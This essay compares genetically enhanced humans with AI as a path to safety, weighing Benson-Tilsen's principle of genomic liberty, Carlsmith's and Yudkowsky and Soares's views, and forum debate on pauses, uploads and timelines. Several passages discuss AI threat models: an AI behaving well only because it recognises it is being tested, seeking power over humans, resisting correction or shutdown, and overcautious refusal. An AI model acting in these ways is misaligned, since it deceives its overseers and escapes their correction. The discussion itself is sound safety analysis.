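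In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that parents should have the right to choose their children's genomes and that the state should mostly stay out of it. He allows six exceptions. A government could restrict:

- choices that are clearly very unsafe
- the removal of a core part of human nature, with empathy, guilt and moral conscience among his examples
- choices that would do extreme harm to other citizens
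- the use of someone's DNA without their consent
- choices by parents too severely impaired to make them
- choices that would permanently prevent a child from communicating its state of mind

Under the exception for harm to others, he thinks a government could plausibly ban parents from making a child who is one in a billion for disagreeableness and one in 600 for lack of conscientiousness, because such a child might well be an extreme psychopath. But well-informed parents could choose a child who is one in 40 for disagreeableness and one in six for lack of conscientiousness, which he thinks might go with creative genius. The two cases are about 6 and 2 SDs from the average for disagreeableness, and he doesn't say where between them the law should set the limit. This hardly matters for now, because with the current score even a shift of 2 SDs would take a genome about 20 SDs from the average.

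The principle also gives some choices extra protection. Parents could try to have a child who would contribute to other people's wellbeing, and two callous parents could move their child closer to the average. But disagreeable parents could also pass on their disagreeableness. Parents would have a very strong right not to intervene at all, which conflicts with Persson and Savulescu's idea of obligatory enhancement. A society that followed the principle would therefore have to rely on persuasion, and the parents least interested in kindness would be the hardest to persuade.

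Benson-Tilsen does guard against some abuses. A government could ban parents from making a child so obedient that it couldn't say anything it hadn't been told to say. The principle would not protect a state that made children itself, perhaps as soldiers, and international bodies could restrict such a state as much as they liked. Parents could probably still legally choose a child somewhat more obedient than average, and he relies on professional rules and social disapproval to discourage such choices. He presents the proposal as a layman's first attempt.

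He expects society to learn from its mistakes by listening to the children. If many people with a trait say they wish their parents had chosen differently, later parents can take notice. This should work well for a painful illness but badly for kindness, because a callous person may be happy being callous, and someone selected for obedience may sincerely thank their parents for it. To find out whether a choice about kindness had gone wrong, society would have to ask the people who live and work with the child.

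## Are enhanced humans a safer bet than artificial minds?

Selecting for kindness would reduce the danger from enhanced people only a little, and most advocates of enhancement accept that some danger will remain. They argue that artificial superintelligence would be worse. That argument justifies enhancement only if an enhanced person is safer than an AI of similar ability and enhanced people's work makes an AI disaster less likely.

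### How different each would be from us

An engineered embryo would have an unusual combination of genetic variants, but each variant already exists in living people. AI developers instead start with billions of random numbers and adjust them until the system's output scores well. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system is trying to do.

A nurse who comforts a patient probably does so because she cares how he feels. An AI might write equally comforting words because such words scored well in training, without anything resembling care. Enhancing the nurse could damage her concern for patients, while making the AI more capable might reveal that it never had any.

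Riccardo Zucco, a commenter under *New cause area*, argues that humans are also preferable because they would certainly be conscious. If an AI that wasn't conscious replaced humanity, nobody would be left to experience anything. But he also thinks superintelligent humans with bad aims might be even more dangerous than a misaligned AI, because emotions, tribal loyalties and biases drive people.

### If values survive in humans, why not in AI?

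Nobody fully understands the human brain, so we would have to trust an enhanced person largely because they had behaved well so far. Someone who accepts good behavior as grounds for trusting humans has some reason to accept it for AI too. An AI system that has behaved well through several increases in ability may continue to do so. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a system through the same tests, which nobody can do with a person.

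In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often treat strange behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as a sign that it is easier. He also points out that developers first train AI on vast amounts of human writing, so a system probably learns early on what honesty and harm are, and these ideas may shape its aims. He still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if we understood them. Carlsmith was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this.

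The comparison still favours modestly enhanced humans. We have long experience of how people with IQs of 130 or 145 behave, but only a few years' experience of capable AI, and an AI may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. But anyone who believes that slight errors in an AI's values would be fatal should worry about similar errors in a human with the same power. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid most of this problem by defending only modest enhancement. Someone who wants to create people with IQs of 300 would need much stronger evidence, perhaps as strong as the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares demand from AI companies.

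### How human-like do safe motives need to be?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to give AIs a tangle of strange drives. They think a superintelligence with such drives would want, and be able to create, a world that is almost worthless to humans. Carlsmith accepts that things would go badly if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could. He thinks developers should build something less ambitious, an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power.

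Such an AI could have fairly alien motives and still be safe. Image-recognition programs classify pictures differently from us, and engineers can fool them with images that wouldn't fool a person, but the programs still recognise cats well enough for practical use. Similarly, Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This difference is dangerous only if those cases come up and the AI does something catastrophic in them.

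Human-like motives may not be enough either. Carlsmith notes that the usual argument for expecting an AI to take over would apply even to one that shared our long-term goals perfectly, because more power would help it achieve them. A kind enhanced person might reason the same way. People also resist correction. Developers can try to retrain an AI or switch it off, but an enhanced researcher would justifiably fight anyone who tried to brainwash or kill him.

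An AI that reliably followed instructions would therefore be safer than an enhanced human in this respect, but building one is hard. Suppose an owner tells an AI to make as much money as possible over ten years without breaking the law. The AI then has a reason to look for harmful but legal methods. If its aversion to lawbreaking is too weak, the AI may break the law when the stakes are high. If the aversion is absolute, it may refuse any action with even a tiny chance of being illegal and become useless.

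Carlsmith gives reasons to be more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that developers can solve such problems. But he also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to refuse power over humans, so he doesn't give much reason to prefer AI to a modestly enhanced person.

### Could designers leave out human weaknesses?

Wei Dai concludes from his work on the unreliability of human values that people might be able to design AI without some human weaknesses. An AI need not feel jealousy or a desire for revenge, for example, while an enhanced person would inherit the capacity for both.

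That claim is about what careful designers could do, and Dai doesn't expect it to happen by default. He has warned for years that AI may turn out worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at science and programming. Training requires either a lot of data or quick feedback that is easy to get, and philosophy and strategy offer neither. An AI that is better at persuasion than at philosophy could slow moral progress by making bad ideas sound convincing.

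He therefore wants AI companies to pause now so that researchers have time to make AI competent in these fields. Another commenter describes his preferred plan as a pause combined with human enhancement, so he seems to regard better-designed AI as something to work towards during a pause rather than a reason to trust the AI that companies are building today.

### Safer than AI may not be safe enough

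In the 2024 discussion under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one commenter ranked a moratorium on AI development first, uploaded minds second and superintelligence made by machine learning last. The commenter preferred uploads to machine-learned superintelligence because they would presumably think and act much more like biological humans. Another agreed with the order but put the moratorium far ahead, expecting uploads to delay a catastrophe by perhaps only a few years.

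He reasoned that humans are fairly safe today because no one person is much more powerful than everyone else. He thought even the nicest human, uploaded and made superintelligent, might destroy everyone by accident, for example with a physics experiment. The first commenter suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them all slowly, so that none got far ahead. He also expected vastly more capable minds to make far fewer mistakes. His critic replied that they would still be human and therefore fallible.

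Both points matter because an upload could run for so long. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fatal accident in each year of experience, it would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one over a million years. At 10,000 times human speed, those million years would take a century. To keep the risk below 10%, the upload would have to cut its yearly chance to about one in ten million. A biological researcher with the original accident rate would have a 0.004% chance of causing a fatal accident in a 40-year career.

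This is a strong reason to distinguish biological enhancement from uploading. But the same MIRI update gives uploading as its example of the enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares want, and Benson-Tilsen expects uploading to change people's values more than any other method. The ranking is also a little misleading because it treats a moratorium as an alternative to enhancement. A moratorium gives people time, but they would still have to decide how to use it. The critic's answer was that the pause should continue until there is a global consensus to proceed.

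### What would enhanced people work on?

Even if enhanced people were safe themselves, many of them might go into AI research. In his 2026 list of counter-arguments, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes blue-sky research, where people look for new ideas about intelligence, from large projects that apply proven ideas with more computers and money. The table summarises why enhancement might speed up the wrong work:

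| Work | What mostly holds it back | Likely effect of enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-sky AI research | Difficult new ideas | Large speed-up |
| Large AI projects | Money, computers and staff | Smaller direct speed-up, but success attracts more money and people |
| Alignment research | Difficult ideas, along with patience, humility and judgement | Speed-up limited by the other traits |
| Regulation of AI | Time to explain, persuade and negotiate | Small speed-up |

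Very able people may also like blue-sky AI research, since it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles, and a person can do it alone. Governments would find it hard to restrict because it needs only ordinary computers and conversation. Large projects are easier to detect because they use data centres, but they can offer enhanced graduates high salaries and prestige, and young people still join them despite many public warnings about AI. The companies running these projects might also work faster if they feared that enhanced people would overtake or stop them.

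Alignment research may benefit less from extra people than ordinary AI research does. Someone trying to make AI more capable can run many experiments and see what works, and a new training method can be useful in many systems. But many of the most important alignment problems may appear only in an AI that is already dangerous. Progress in alignment often means learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers have to understand most of those failures before they can contribute. Benson-Tilsen therefore suggests that alignment might benefit mainly from a few extraordinarily able people, while ordinary AI research also benefits from many fairly able ones.

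However, a small IQ gain for everyone would increase the number of extraordinary people by a larger factor than the number of moderately gifted people. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone gained 7 points, the number of people above 130 would nearly triple, while the number above 175 would rise about tenfold. This partly answers the worry, if people at the top gain as much as everyone else.

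Enhancement also might not help if it sped up all research equally. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. If enhanced researchers doubled the pace of both, dangerous AI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 15, still too late. The solution would arrive in time only if enhancement sped up alignment research more than 1.5 times as much as it sped up AI research.

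Benson-Tilsen doesn't hold all of these views, but he says that some of them give him real pause.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

In 2025, Benson-Tilsen gave several reasons why enhancement would make an AI disaster less likely. For example, faster progress by humans would weaken both the motive for building superintelligence and the public excuse for it. A company could no longer say that only AI can cure cancer if enhanced biologists were already curing it.

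Benson-Tilsen also thinks more intelligent people would find the danger from AI more concrete. If a nurse tries to draw your blood with a needle she has just used on someone with HIV, you will pull your arm away even though you can't see the virus, because you know enough for the danger to feel real. He hopes more intelligent AI researchers would understand their own work in the same way. Most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die, so they would stop if they realised they were building something that would kill them.

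AI researchers might also find it harder to dismiss warnings. A researcher can now tell himself that his critics don't understand the technology. That would be harder if many people who were obviously more capable and better informed than he was said that nobody should build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that enhanced people could help even without solving alignment, because designing treaties, professional rules and social norms is also difficult intellectual work. Benson-Tilsen responds similarly to the complaint that society directs talented people into dangerous work, which he sees as another hard problem that more intelligent people might help solve.

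These arguments are strongest if enhanced people come to believe that AI is dangerous. If most of them decided it was safe, their reputation would silence the critics instead. Evidence on bias gives some reason to doubt that they would judge the risks well, since intelligent people aren't much better than others at judging matters in which they have a stake, and well-paid AI researchers have a large stake in AI.

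### Few very able people work on the problem now

The best evidence against the hopeful view is Wei Dai's comment that almost none of the world's most able people work on AI risk. He gives the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Dai writes that ten years ago, one could have said such people had never thought about AI. That excuse no longer works, so he now favours enhancement less than he did.

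A reply in the same thread argues that strategic competence, like wisdom, deep philosophical ability, a thorough understanding of other people and skill at organising large groups, seems to need high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. People with these traits would achieve much more with a higher IQ. A very intelligent person without them might compensate through hard work and good ideas learned from others, but only inefficiently. The reply still concludes that enhancement is valuable, and adds that parents and communities should also try to develop the missing traits.

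Suppose one person in a thousand has the other traits, whatever their IQ. By a rough calculation, a country of 100 million people would have about 135,000 people with an IQ above 145, and about 135 of them would also have the traits. If 1% of the population gained 30 IQ points, those numbers would rise to about 292,000 and 292.

The number of good strategists would more than double, which supports the reply. But these few hundred people would still make up only one in a thousand of the very able, and the other 290,000 or so could be creating new problems. The extra strategists might help if one good treaty can restrain a whole field, but probably wouldn't if they had to persuade each researcher separately.

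### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's argument that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest comes from *The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. They argue that anyone who thinks both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad has to explain why the present level is close to the best one.

Someone who opposes enhancement because it would speed up dangerous AI research could consistently argue that lower intelligence would be safer. But few people would accept this conclusion, because a less intelligent population would also be worse at medicine, diplomacy and preventing other disasters.

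Benson-Tilsen himself raises a better reply, which is that institutions have adapted to people as they are. A sudden fall in intelligence could disrupt those institutions, and so could a sudden rise, so an opponent can reject both changes without being biased.

Bostrom and Ord anticipate part of this reply. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that scientists offer a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Most people would accept it. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will slowly become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to damage people's brains to prevent this, even though institutions would have to adapt.

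The thought experiment is a good argument against the idea that today's intelligence is ideal. It is less convincing about AI, because it imagines everyone's intelligence rising slowly and together. If a small group gained 50 IQ points within a few years, regulators would have much less chance to keep up. The objection about institutions is therefore mainly a reason to enhance people slowly and widely, and AI may develop too quickly for that.

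### Can enhancement arrive in time?

Zucco estimates that an enhanced child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Benson-Tilsen estimates 15 to 20, because John von Neumann was making important contributions to mathematics at about 20. Scientists would first have to develop the technology for strong enhancement, which Benson-Tilsen guesses might take five to ten years with ample funding. On these estimates, the first strongly enhanced researchers could start work between about 2046 and 2061. The commenter who expects enhancement to take two generations puts useful results in the 2070s.

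Forecasts for AI vary widely, but most are earlier than this. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median forecast of 2050 from its expert panel. That forecast uses a demanding standard, AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical job, and assumes that such AI arrives before 2100. The same commenter expects general AI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that.

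If the Metaculus forecast is right, a child conceived in 2026 will be about five when general AI arrives. If the expert median is right, the first strongly enhanced people might just have started their careers by then. Enhancing adults could in theory be faster. Benson-Tilsen mentions implants and signalling molecules, but neither is close to working.

Benson-Tilsen replies that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AI will probably come first. He estimates that having strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point, even with a 50% chance of general AI within 15 years. This is plausible on simple assumptions. If the chance of AI arriving stays the same every year, it has about a 6% chance of arriving between years 40 and 50, and enhanced people would need to prevent a disaster in one-sixth of those cases to lower the risk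 by one percentage point. But on the same assumptions, AI has an 84% chance of arriving before year 40, in which case the enhanced people would come too late.

This is why Yudkowsky and Soares treat a halt to AI development as a precondition, and why Benson-Tilsen calls a pause or slowdown the top priority. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* lists an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI as one of the institute's three objectives, but no such agreement exists yet.

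Some people would rather pause later, when AI is capable enough to speed up other research. More capable AI might shorten the laboratory work on enhancement, but enhanced children would still need about two decades to grow up. Dai also questions the assumption that there can be only one pause. He argues that an early pause would set a precedent and build the institutions needed for a later one.

A halt would have to last roughly 20 to 35 years to be useful for germline engineering. Governments could in principle enforce limits on large data centres for that long, but they would have much more trouble stopping blue-sky research on ordinary computers. By the time the enhanced children grew up, researchers might have found ways to build dangerous AI with far less computing power, which would make the halt much harder to enforce.
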